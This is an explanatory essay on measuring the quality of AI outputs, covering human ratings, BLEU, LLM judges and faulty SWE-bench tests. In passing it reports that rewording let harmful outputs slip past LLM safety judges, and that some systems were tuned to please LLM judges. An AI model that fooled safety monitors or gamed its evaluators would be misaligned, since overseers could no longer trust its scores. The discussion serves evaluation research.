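# Validity and reliability in judging AI output: human ratings and automatic metrics

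## What validity and reliability mean when text is scored

Anyone who builds or uses a language model needs some way to score the answers, summaries, translations and computer programs it writes. A person who scores outputs is a rater, and the raters whose scores an evaluator pools make up a panel. An automatic metric is any procedure that scores an output without a person judging that output. Reliability and validity, two concepts from educational and psychological testing, help evaluators decide how far to trust human ratings and automatic metrics. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement under equivalent conditions. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, for example that a translation is accurate. The property that the evaluator wants the score to capture, in this case the accuracy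 of the translation, is called the construct.

In an invented example, someone asks a model why leaves turn yellow, and the model replies, "In autumn the green chlorophyll decays, so yellow pigments already in the leaf become visible." Three raters score the reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and give it 4, 5 and 3. One automatic metric calculates the fraction of the reply's words that also occur in a reference text, a human-written answer: "Leaves turn yellow because chlorophyll breaks down and exposes other pigments." Three of the reply's fifteen words do (chlorophyll, yellow and pigments), so this metric returns 0.20. The other metric is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score outputs, and it returns 5.

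The raters' average of 4 is evidence about experienced quality, which is how good an output is for the people who read or use it. But a fourth rater might give a 2, and the three scores do not show whether the rater who gave a 3 was stricter, less attentive or had a different idea of helpfulness. The overlap score will be 0.20 every time it is computed, but it will also be 0.20 if "decays" is changed to "increases", which makes the reply false and still leaves an overlap of three words in fifteen. A single run of the LLM judge cannot show whether its 5 would become a 4 on the next run or stay a 5 every time because it scores fluent prose higher.

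Human ratings and metric scores disagree in the same way on real translations. In *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, Wei (2019) picked out the worst disagreements between raters and BLEU, a metric that counts shared words and phrases, on Chinese-to-English translations from a 2017 competition. One system, given a sentence that means "Lanzmann wrote", left the name in Chinese characters. Raters scored the translation far below average, at −1.245 on a standardised scale, while BLEU gave it 0.707 out of 1. An accurate paraphrase about the closure of two factories got 0.355 from the raters and 0.066 from BLEU. These are extreme cases, and Wei notes that good translations with such low BLEU scores were rare.

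### Kinds of rating and kinds of metric

On a rating scale, a rater gives each output a number, such as 1 to 5 for fluency. In the competition that Wei describes, the raters were crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online and usually have no expert training. They moved a slider along a 100-point scale, and the organisers restated each score as a deviation from that worker's average so that scores from harsh and generous workers could be compared. Pairwise choice is simpler for the rater, who sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. This avoids having to decide what a 4 means, but the result doesn't show whether either output is good. In error marking, a rater highlights each mistake and labels its type and severity, and the score is a weighted count of the marks. This is slow and usually requires expertise, but it records what was wrong.

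Automatic metrics differ more widely. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and, for summaries, ROUGE compare an output with a reference text word by word. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words instead, so a synonym can earn credit. COMET is a neural network trained on human scores of past translations to predict the score of a new one. An LLM judge follows written instructions, often without a reference text, and may return a different score on the next run. For programs, the evaluator runs the model's code and checks whether it produces the expected results. Most of these methods still depend on people, who wrote the reference text, gave the scores used to train COMET, or decided what the software tests should check.

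### True score and error

Classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work of 1904, makes reliability into a number. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, carried it over from school examinations to generated text. An observed score $X$ is a true score $T$ plus an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The theory assumes that the error averages out to zero over repetitions and is unrelated to the true score. The variance of the observed scores (their spread around the average) then splits into a part from the true scores and a part from the errors. Reliability is the first part as a share of the whole:

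$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

If the true scores of a batch of answers and a rater's errors both have a variance of 0.5, the rater's reliability is 0.50. The errors have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a typical score is about 0.7 points away from the true score.

Nobody can observe $T$, so evaluators estimate reliability by measuring twice. Two scores for the same output share the true part and have separate errors, so their covariance is the variance of $T$. Dividing that covariance by the variance of the observed scores gives the ratio above, so reliability equals the correlation between two equivalent sets of scores.

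Reliability depends on what the evaluator repeats. Running a metric again on the same outputs tests what Xiao and colleagues call stability, and a word-overlap metric is perfectly stable. Using different outputs from the same systems tests what they call consistency. The same metric may do worse on this test, because a system's average can depend on which hundred news articles it had to summarise. Human ratings are usually repeated with a different rater. A statement that a score "has a reliability of 0.8" is therefore incomplete without a description of what was repeated.

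The ratio also depends on how much the outputs differ from one another. With the error variance fixed at 0.5, reliability is 0.80 if the true scores have a variance of 2, but 0.17 if they have a variance of 0.1. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Zhu wrote 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain, so the correct verdicts were known from the start. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. In a simulation with the same error rate, a standard coefficient of internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied. On the 210 answers themselves, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones. Zhu therefore objects to an earlier paper by Choi and colleagues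 that treated models with reliability below 0.7 as unfit for judging, since a low figure may only mean that the outputs were all about equally good.

### Random and systematic error

The term "true score" is misleading. The true score, $T$, is the average that a procedure would settle on if it were repeated endlessly, and that average may not be correct. If a panel always favours longer answers, that preference is part of $T$, so it counts as signal in a reliability coefficient.

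Random error varies from one measurement to the next and cancels out in an average, while systematic error, or bias, keeps its direction however many measurements are averaged. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, follows the usual practice of treating random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. Zhu's judge had a substantial bias. Its totals correlated at 0.921 with the correct ones but were too high by an average of 0.46 of a checklist item. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Averaging more runs would remove the part of this error that varies between runs but would not make the judge less generous. Correlation can't reveal a constant excess, because adding half a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

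Whether such an error matters depends on the decision the scores are used to make. If it raises every output's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but outputs that should fail can reach the pass mark. If it raises one system's scores more than another's, it can reverse the result of comparing them.

### What more raters buy

Averaging over several raters leaves the true variance alone and divides the error variance by the number of raters, as long as their errors are independent. The Spearman–Brown formula follows directly. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $K$ equivalent raters has reliability

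$$r_K = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.50$, three raters give a reliability of $1.5/2 = 0.75$ and five give $2.5/3 = 0.83$. Reaching 0.90 takes nine raters, and reaching 0.95 takes ten more.

Evaluators get similar numbers in practice. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) had three trained raters score each of 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. Reliability on the three criteria was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single rater and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), which studies second-language learners' speech rather than written text, had 80 raters for each recording. The implied reliability for fluency was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979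 for all 80 together.

The variance of ratings differs between translations and nobody knows it in advance, so the organisers of the translation competition set the panel size empirically. They collected about a hundred ratings for each of a small number of translations, then checked how many they had to average before the result agreed well with the average of the rest. They used that number as the panel size for everything else.

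Averaging ratings cannot remove errors that the raters share. Raters who misunderstand the instructions in the same way, or who all prefer confident prose, do not make independent errors, and neither do repeated runs of one LLM judge.

### The correlation ceiling

The usual way to check an automatic metric is to correlate its scores with a panel's, and random error weakens that correlation. Noise in the panel's scores spreads them out without making them follow the metric any more closely. The correlation that an evaluator observes is therefore smaller than the true one, by a factor that depends on both reliabilities:

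$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{\text{metric}} \; r_{\text{panel}}}$$

Since $\rho_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the square root is an upper limit. For a perfectly repeatable metric, the limit is the square root of the panel's reliability, and this is the correlation ceiling. The table shows one such metric, with a true correlation of 0.80, for panels of increasing size. For now, we assume that the panel's true scores are the quality the evaluator cares about.

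| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their average | Correlation ceiling | Correlation the metric shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The same metric scores 0.57 against one rater and 0.73 against five, though a reader who saw the two figures in separate papers would probably think the second metric better. If the metric is an LLM judge whose scores vary slightly between runs, with a reliability of 0.90, the figures drop further, to 0.54 and 0.69.

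Very noisy ratings can make a comparison nearly useless. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against workers' ratings, split the raters for each occupation into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages. The median correlation was 0.049. The Spearman–Brown formula turns this into a reliability of 0.093 for the full set, which limits a judge's expected correlation with the ratings to about 0.30. The paper rightly presents this ceiling as uncertain, because the half-sample correlation could lie anywhere from 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40. The calculation also mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks they happened to see. Reliability in the same data was 0.731 at the level of broader families, so ratings that are too noisy for one purpose may be usable for a coarser one.

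The speech study shows another way to misread a ceiling. By the same formula, one of its raters should correlate at about 0.60 with the average of all 80, and the measured correlation was 0.62. A perfect scorer could reach 0.99. A metric that scores 0.65 has "beaten human agreement" only in that it beat one noisy rater, and it is still far below 0.99.

An evaluator can also estimate what the correlation would be without noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is called the correction for attenuation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to the link between an information score and the accuracy of an LLM judge, raising one observed correlation from 0.498 to 0.68. However, the correction magnifies any mistake in the reliabilities. For some rows, the paper used half-sample reliabilities without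 adjusting them to full length by the Spearman–Brown formula. In one case this raised a correlation from 0.328 to 0.62, when the adjusted reliabilities would have given about 0.48. A corrected correlation is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the uncorrected one and both reliabilities.

Averaging over outputs works much like averaging over raters. An item-level score rates one output, and a system-level score averages over all of a system's outputs on a test set. Wei reports that for translation into English, BLEU correlated with human scores above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the item level. Noise in single scores explains part of that gap. Wei's own explanation is that a metric may distinguish some levels of quality but not others, which can be enough to rank whole systems.

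### Agreement beyond chance

For labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the obvious statistic is the share of cases on which two raters agree. It flatters them when one label is common. Suppose two raters label 100 answers. Both call 80 acceptable and 5 unacceptable, and they disagree on 15, so they agree on 85%. But the first rater called 90 answers acceptable and the second 85, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

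$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} = 0.32$$

If the two labels had been about equally common, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70. So kappa, like reliability, depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the case above, it also comes to 0.32. It can be used with any number of raters, even when some scores are missing, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts far less than a 1 against a 5. It also falls when one rater always scores a point lower than another, a difference that doesn't affect a correlation.

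Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement often differ noticeably. When three people labeled 478 edited claims for *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), raw agreement was 0.852 and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.776. None of these coefficients identifies the cause of a disagreement. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) computed Pearson correlation, kappa and alpha between LLM judges and people, and found that all three gave broadly similar results and little insight into where the differences came from.

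### Validity, and how a reliable score can lack it

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes several ways of showing that a test works. Concurrent validity, one of the two that matter most for scoring text, is the correlation between a test and an accepted criterion measured at about the same time. It is the natural thing to check when a cheaper test is proposed as a substitute for a more expensive one, and the paper's example is replacing dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. An automatic metric has concurrent validity if it correlates well with expert ratings.

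The check is only as good as the criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl point out that the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. When no single criterion is decisive, an investigator has to ask about construct validity, which is whether a score reflects the property it is taken to measure. This requires a pattern of evidence: the score should correlate with some things, be unrelated to others, and change when the construct changes. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. It then proved more regular than touch, gave different observers the same answer, and eventually fit a physical theory of heat, so people came to see touch, the original criterion, as the worse measure. A metric that began as an imitation of human raters could likewise turn out to be better than the raters, but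 showing this would take the same wider evidence, since a high correlation with the raters could not establish it.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test. For example, a word-overlap score may be good evidence that a translation resembles the reference text but poor evidence that it is accurate. Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. The measure can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as when software tests check a program's output but not whether the code is maintainable. It can also pick up something unrelated to the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

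That second failure explains how a score can be highly reliable and still invalid, because the part that measures something else can be as consistent as the rest. For example, an LLM judge's scores might reflect quality and answer length equally, with a variance of 1 from each and 0.22 from random error. If length and quality are unrelated, the judge's reliability is 2/2.22, or 0.90, but its correlation with quality is only 0.67.

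Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave a practical way to catch this. They describe reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something, and validity as agreement between two very different ways, with a continuum in between. In one of their examples, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. These ratings correlated at 0.74 with the same children's ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test had a reliability of only 0.28, but correcting for unreliability still raises the 0.13 correlation to only about 0.27. The children were apparently reporting a general impression of their classmates consistently. Xiao and colleagues noticed a milder form of this in experts' scores for the coherence and relevance of summaries.

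Chen and colleagues tested LLM judges for the same weakness. They gave seven judges scientific claims and asked whether each claim went further than its evidence. Then they edited the claims. Some edits changed only the register, format or word order. Others changed the claim itself, for instance by extending it to a wider population or deleting a hedge such as "may". Human annotators confirmed which edits changed the claim. On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits, but they changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim, and for 21.0% of the deleted hedges. In an extreme case, the LLM judge in a study by Han and colleagues gave 59 of 60 interpretations the same top score for coherence. Such scores are almost perfectly repeatable, but they don't help distinguish good interpretations from poor ones.

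*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that LLM judges can score high on the standard coefficients of agreement with people and still lead evaluators to find differences between systems where none exist. For most coefficients on rating-scale data, this risk was greatest when agreement was high.

### How reliability limits validity

Adding raters, or making the instructions clearer without narrowing them, raises both reliability and validity. The two can conflict when an evaluator gets more agreement by changing the question. For example, raters who are asked "does this answer contain a numbered list?" instead of "is this answer helpful?" will agree almost perfectly, but their ratings will be a much worse measure of helpfulness.

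Reliability limits validity because no score can correlate with anything, including the construct, more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. A rater with a reliability of 0.50 whose errors are all random correlates at 0.71 with quality. The repeatable metric from the table correlates at 0.80, so it is more valid than this rater for ranking single outputs, even though the rater judges quality directly and the metric measures a stand-in for it. The average of two such raters correlates at 0.82, which makes it slightly more valid than the metric.

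That calculation favors the raters by assuming that they share no systematic error. They might instead share a preference for some irrelevant feature, so that even an endless panel would correlate at only 0.85 with quality. Three raters would then reach 0.74, five would reach 0.78, and it would take eight to match the metric. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether the limit is 0.85 or 1, because an error that every rater shares looks like agreement in the data.

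## The case for human judgement as the standard

How good a text is to read depends on its readers. A medicine leaflet is clear if patients understand it, and a reply is helpful if it helps the person who asked. People who treat human judgement as the standard conclude that a metric should be trusted only where it predicts what readers would say. Raters may be few, hurried or badly chosen, as crowdworkers often are, but on this view that is a reason to find better raters or more of them.

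Helpfulness to readers doesn't exist apart from readers, so the thermometer is a poor precedent for trusting automatic metrics over human ratings. People came to trust the thermometer over their sense of touch, but heat exists whether or not anyone feels it, so an instrument could turn out to track it better than skin does.

What readers would say about a text is not always a reliable standard, because they can miss errors that matter. A patient who reads "take the tablets with food" can't know that the translator dropped a "not", and may rate the leaflet highly. The view is therefore more defensible if the standard is the judgement of readers who know what matters, which for a translation means raters who can check its meaning, or if the standard is what happens when people act on the text.

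Reiter, in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), compared metrics with surrogate endpoints in clinical medicine. Researchers may judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood, although their real concern is whether patients live longer or better. This is sensible only if other studies have linked the amount of virus to those outcomes. Reiter borrowed a threshold from a German institute that assesses treatments, which in effect accepts a surrogate only if reliable studies show a correlation of at least 0.70 with the real outcome.

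### How BLEU counts words

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU for machine translation in 2002. The procedure breaks an output into every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each length, it works out the share of runs that also occur in the reference text, crediting no run more often than the reference contains it. With $p_1$ to $p_4$ as the four shares,

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

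where $B$ is a penalty for brevity. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and $e^{1-r/c}$ if the output has $c$ words and the reference has a larger number, $r$. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words it was sure of.

Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take the tablets with food", and two systems translate the same sentence:

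| Output | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should take the tablets with food | 8 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.61 |
| avoid eating when you take this medicine | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The first output reverses the doctor's instructions to the patient. The second is correct but shares only the word "take" with the reference. Anyone who knew the original would rank them the other way round.

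BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets with several references per sentence. This reduces the problem, since a second reference beginning "avoid eating" would earn the paraphrase some credit. But even with several references, nonsense can score about as well as a sensible translation. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), took an 18-word translation (counting punctuation marks as words) about a man boarding a plane, with four references. Ten of its 17 pairs of adjacent words matched. Cutting the translation at the seven mismatches and shuffling the eight pieces loses none of those matches, so 8!, or 40,320, orderings score about the same, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken".

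### What the validation studies found

The evidence for BLEU in 2002 was that its scores correlated with human judgements of five Chinese-to-English systems. But in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute, the entry that human judges ranked first of seven Arabic-to-English entries came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated that BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in the entries' human scores for adequacy (how much of the content the translation kept) and 0.2% for fluency. When they left that entry out, the figures rose to 87% and 74%.

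With only seven data points, a single one can change a correlation substantially, so these percentages are fragile. How the entries were produced is more informative. English speakers made the unusual one by choosing among machine-suggested phrases and editing the result, while the other six came from statistical systems of one type, most of them tuned to raise their BLEU scores. BLEU ranked the similar systems well but misplaced the entry produced differently.

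The team then checked this with Systran, a translator built on hand-written rules. They trained a statistical system on a sixty-fourth of the available data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's, and had three judges rate 300 sentences from each. The ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality. The team still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system, but advised against using it to compare systems that work in different ways.

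Word overlap is an even weaker measure of quality in conversation, because good replies to the same message can differ completely. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. A model's reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing, which is just as sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0.

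For replies to Twitter conversations, the best version of BLEU, which counts matching single words and word pairs, correlated with people's ratings at 0.36, and ROUGE at 0.12. For technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric's rank correlation reached 0.13. Noise in the ratings can't explain these low correlations, because the ratings from two random halves of the judges correlated at about 0.95, which means a metric could reach a correlation of nearly 0.99.

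Even the 0.36 fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", so part of the agreement came from material with little meaning. The single-word version of BLEU also scored replies higher when they were about as long as the reference, with an average of 0.17 against 0.10 for the rest, although people rated the two groups almost equally (2.66 and 2.57). Metrics based on word embeddings separated weak models from strong ones with very narrow margins of error, which a researcher without human ratings would have taken as a sign that the metrics worked.

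Reiter gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. The correlations mostly cleared the 0.70 threshold only when BLEU was used to score whole translation systems. They were poor for single translations and for other kinds of generated text. Even the correlations for whole systems were unreliable. At WMT, the annual machine translation competition, the correlation for English-to-German news was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Small numbers of systems probably explain some of this variation, but anyone choosing a metric for the next competition would have had little idea what correlation to expect.

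The review also gives reasons to doubt human ratings. Only one of the 34 papers compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people did a task using the text, and all of its correlations were low or negative. None of the papers studied real users. The human evaluations were nearly always opinions given by paid workers or researchers in an artificial setting, and Reiter considers measured outcomes in real use stronger evidence. Ratings are closer to the quality people experience than BLEU's word matching is, but they still measure it indirectly.

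These findings did little to change researchers' habits. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that BLEU was still the most used metric. Automatic metrics appeared in 98 of the papers and human evaluation in 59, and few authors checked whether the two agreed. Authors justified five of more than 600 uses of a metric by its correlation with human judgement.

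### Four assumptions behind LLM judges

Many evaluators have since moved to LLM judges, which can recognise a paraphrase. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* collects evidence against four assumptions behind the move: that LLM judges are good proxies for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they are scalable, and that they are cheap.

The case for treating LLM judges as proxies for human raters rests on correlations with published human ratings, often those in SummEval, a collection of scored summaries. SummEval's raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, defined as whether its sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study had its LLM judge score summaries singly, from 1 to 3, using its own definition of fluency. Another used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100 and labelled the bottom grade "disfluency", which properly refers to a speech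 disorder. A third gave no definition. When the judge and the raters were given different instructions, a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

A review of twenty years of human evaluation, which the paper cites, found that researchers often left their criteria undefined and gave raters vague instructions. This is probably the paper's most serious objection, because it removes the main evidence for LLM judges, which is their agreement with human ratings. It also weakens the case for using those ratings as the standard. Defenders of human judgement can answer that vague questions are a fault of particular studies, which researchers can correct by asking clearer ones, and that agreement with badly collected ratings doesn't show that a metric is good.

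On capability, the paper cites experiments in which LLM judges applied a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and confused fluency with relevance. LLM judges often give plausible reasons for a score, but the studies that praise those reasons did not test whether they reflect how the judge reached the score. Features such as the length and order of the answers can also affect the result. In one study of models that screen outputs for safety, small changes in wording led a judge to pass up to 100% of the harmful outputs. Those experiments used older models, but newer ones appear to have the same problem. In the 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, the judges kept their verdicts after most edits that changed a scientific claim.

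LLM judges can score far more outputs than any human panel could. The concern the paper raises about scale is that developers now use closely related models to write training data, to reward a model during training and to grade the finished product. Judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family, so a score may rise without any gain for readers. The paper acknowledges that nobody has thoroughly measured how much this overlap inflates the scores judges give on popular benchmarks.

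The paper concedes that LLM judges are usually cheaper than people, but objects that the price leaves out harms such as energy and water use and the lost income of crowdworkers. Those are reasons to hesitate over using LLM judges, but they have little bearing on whether a score reflects the quality people experience. The comparison with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, is more relevant. Researchers also welcomed it as cheap and scalable, and the quality of the data then declined despite attention checks and screening. Because those data came from people, the same concern applies to cheap human ratings.

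### Software tests that reject correct programs

Tests of computer code might seem to avoid these problems because they run the program and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known sets, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to repair the fault without seeing the tests. Some tests fail before the repair and should pass after a correct one, while others check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

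People vetted these tests with some care. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that tests in the original, larger collection were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems, with three developers per problem, and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark on new models, now labels it "Flawed". Its description of the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems still contained errors.

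The errors were more common than that. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). The audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set of 500. But those 82 make up 16% of the set even if all the others are sound.

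In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. In one, the task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose and the problem description never mentions. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before any test checks its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

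Such a test normally gives the same result when run again, so the score is almost perfectly reliable but still misrepresents the program. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems rated almost impossible in the audit. For one of them, the hidden tests required an option described in later release notes for the software, and the model recalled that option in its written reasoning. Passing therefore partly measured whether the model had seen the answer in training.

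Tests can also accept code that people would reject. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 repairs by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each repair, and they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were because the repair broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

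The maintainers were not consistent either. They accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had adopted, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After that correction, the models' average score was still 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. METR points out that the models had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, so the gap does not measure the best the models could do. When the maintainers looked at repairs that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. That is far below OpenAI's figure, presumably because OpenAI examined the problems where faulty tests were most likely.

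OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public problems, as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken, including some whose tests let incomplete repairs pass. In this second audit, a review that relied on AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

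In both audits, people found the faults by asking whether a solution did what the description required, and the human-judgement view holds that people are the authority on that question. But three developers had also approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified. The later review had more people on each case, and a model's repeated failures showed them which cases to check. The episode is evidence for careful human judgement, but it also shows the risk of relying on a single round of review.

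### What better metrics change

Much of the evidence against automatic metrics concerns BLEU, which counts matching words, so it is a weaker argument against trained metrics and LLM judges, which do not. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), the trained metrics MetricX and COMET agreed with human judgements best of the four metrics compared, although neither had been trained on ratings of Esperanto. BLEU's agreement with human judgements was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), raters of Hausa translations ranked GPT-4o above Claude, while BLEU ranked Claude first, but a comparison of only three systems proves little by itself.

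The reply succeeds against the medicine example. A metric that recognises paraphrase need not give "avoid eating when you take this medicine" a zero, so BLEU's behaviour is no longer a good reason to dismiss automatic scoring. The reply is weaker against the claim that a metric's authority comes from people. MetricX and COMET are trained on human scores, and the Esperanto researchers could tell they were better than BLEU only by comparing all three with human judgements.

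Evaluators also cannot assume that a metric's good result will carry over to new material. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed metrics from word overlap to LLM judges and found inconsistent correlations with human judgement in every generation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, ranked that year's entries by combining two LLM judges with three trained metrics. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++ because nobody had established that the modern metrics were reliable for those languages, even though chrF++, which counts shared strings of characters, has a poor record of agreement with people.

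The modern metrics also produce conflicting rankings. For translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, MetricX ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini 2.5 Pro ninth, while an LLM judge based on GPT-4.1 ranked Gemini first and Shy-hunyuan-MT seventh. Averaging the two doesn't resolve the conflict without some reason to think their errors cancel, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that scores from different trained metrics often rise and fall together. Some entrants had also trained their systems to score well with the same kind of LLM judge. The organisers called human evaluation "indispensable" and announced that its results would replace the automatic ranking.

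Even when human judgement is the standard, a good metric can be more valid than one noisy rater. WMT could not afford human evaluation for every system. It planned human evaluation for only half of its 32 language pairs, typically with 18 systems in each, and used the automatic ranking as the official result for every system left out.

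## The case for automatic metrics over the ratings one can afford

Automatic metrics are cheaper than human ratings, and Wei and Jia (2021) argue in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that a metric can also give the better answer. For Wei and Jia, the goal of an evaluation is to identify the better of two systems, meaning the one that would have the higher average if raters scored an unlimited number of outputs from both. A real panel's average is an unbiased estimate of that long-run average, but it can be far off when there are few ratings. A metric's average barely changes from one batch of outputs to the next, but it may be systematically too high or too low.

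Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B on a 100-point scale, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 600 ratings per system, the standard error of the measured gap (its typical distance from the true gap) is

$$25\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{600}+\tfrac{1}{600}} = 1.44$$

The measured gap then falls below zero in 24% of studies, which wrongly rank B above A. A metric might show A ahead by only 0.5 points on average, with a standard error of 0.2. The metric is biased, understating A's lead by half, but it ranks B above A only 0.6% of the time. Matching that error rate with human raters would take about 7,800 ratings per system.

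A slightly larger bias makes the metric useless for this comparison. If the expected gap is −0.5, with the same standard error, B scores higher 99.4% of the time. Scoring more outputs makes this worse, because a smaller standard error makes A less likely to come out ahead by chance. The bias can't be detected from the metric's scores alone, since the expected gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero in both cases.

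An evaluator therefore needs to know how often a metric scores the worse system higher. In this example, the metric is a better choice than 600 ratings per system if that happens in fewer than about 24% of such pairs.

### Splitting the error into noise, bias and variance

Counting how often a metric disagrees with a panel doesn't give that share directly. The panel is sometimes wrong, and the metric's scores depend a little on which outputs it saw. Wei and Jia separate these effects with a formula from machine learning. For one pair of systems,

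$$\text{observed error} = c_0 \cdot \text{noise} + \text{bias} + c_1 \cdot \text{variance}$$

Noise is the chance that the panel rates the worse system higher. Bias is 0 if the metric would score the better system higher given unlimited outputs, and 1 if it would score the worse one higher. Variance is the chance that the metric's ranking on a limited batch differs from its ranking on unlimited outputs. The multiplier $c_0$ is twice the chance that the metric ranks the systems correctly on a limited batch, minus 1, and $c_1$ is 1 when bias is 0 and −1 when bias is 1.

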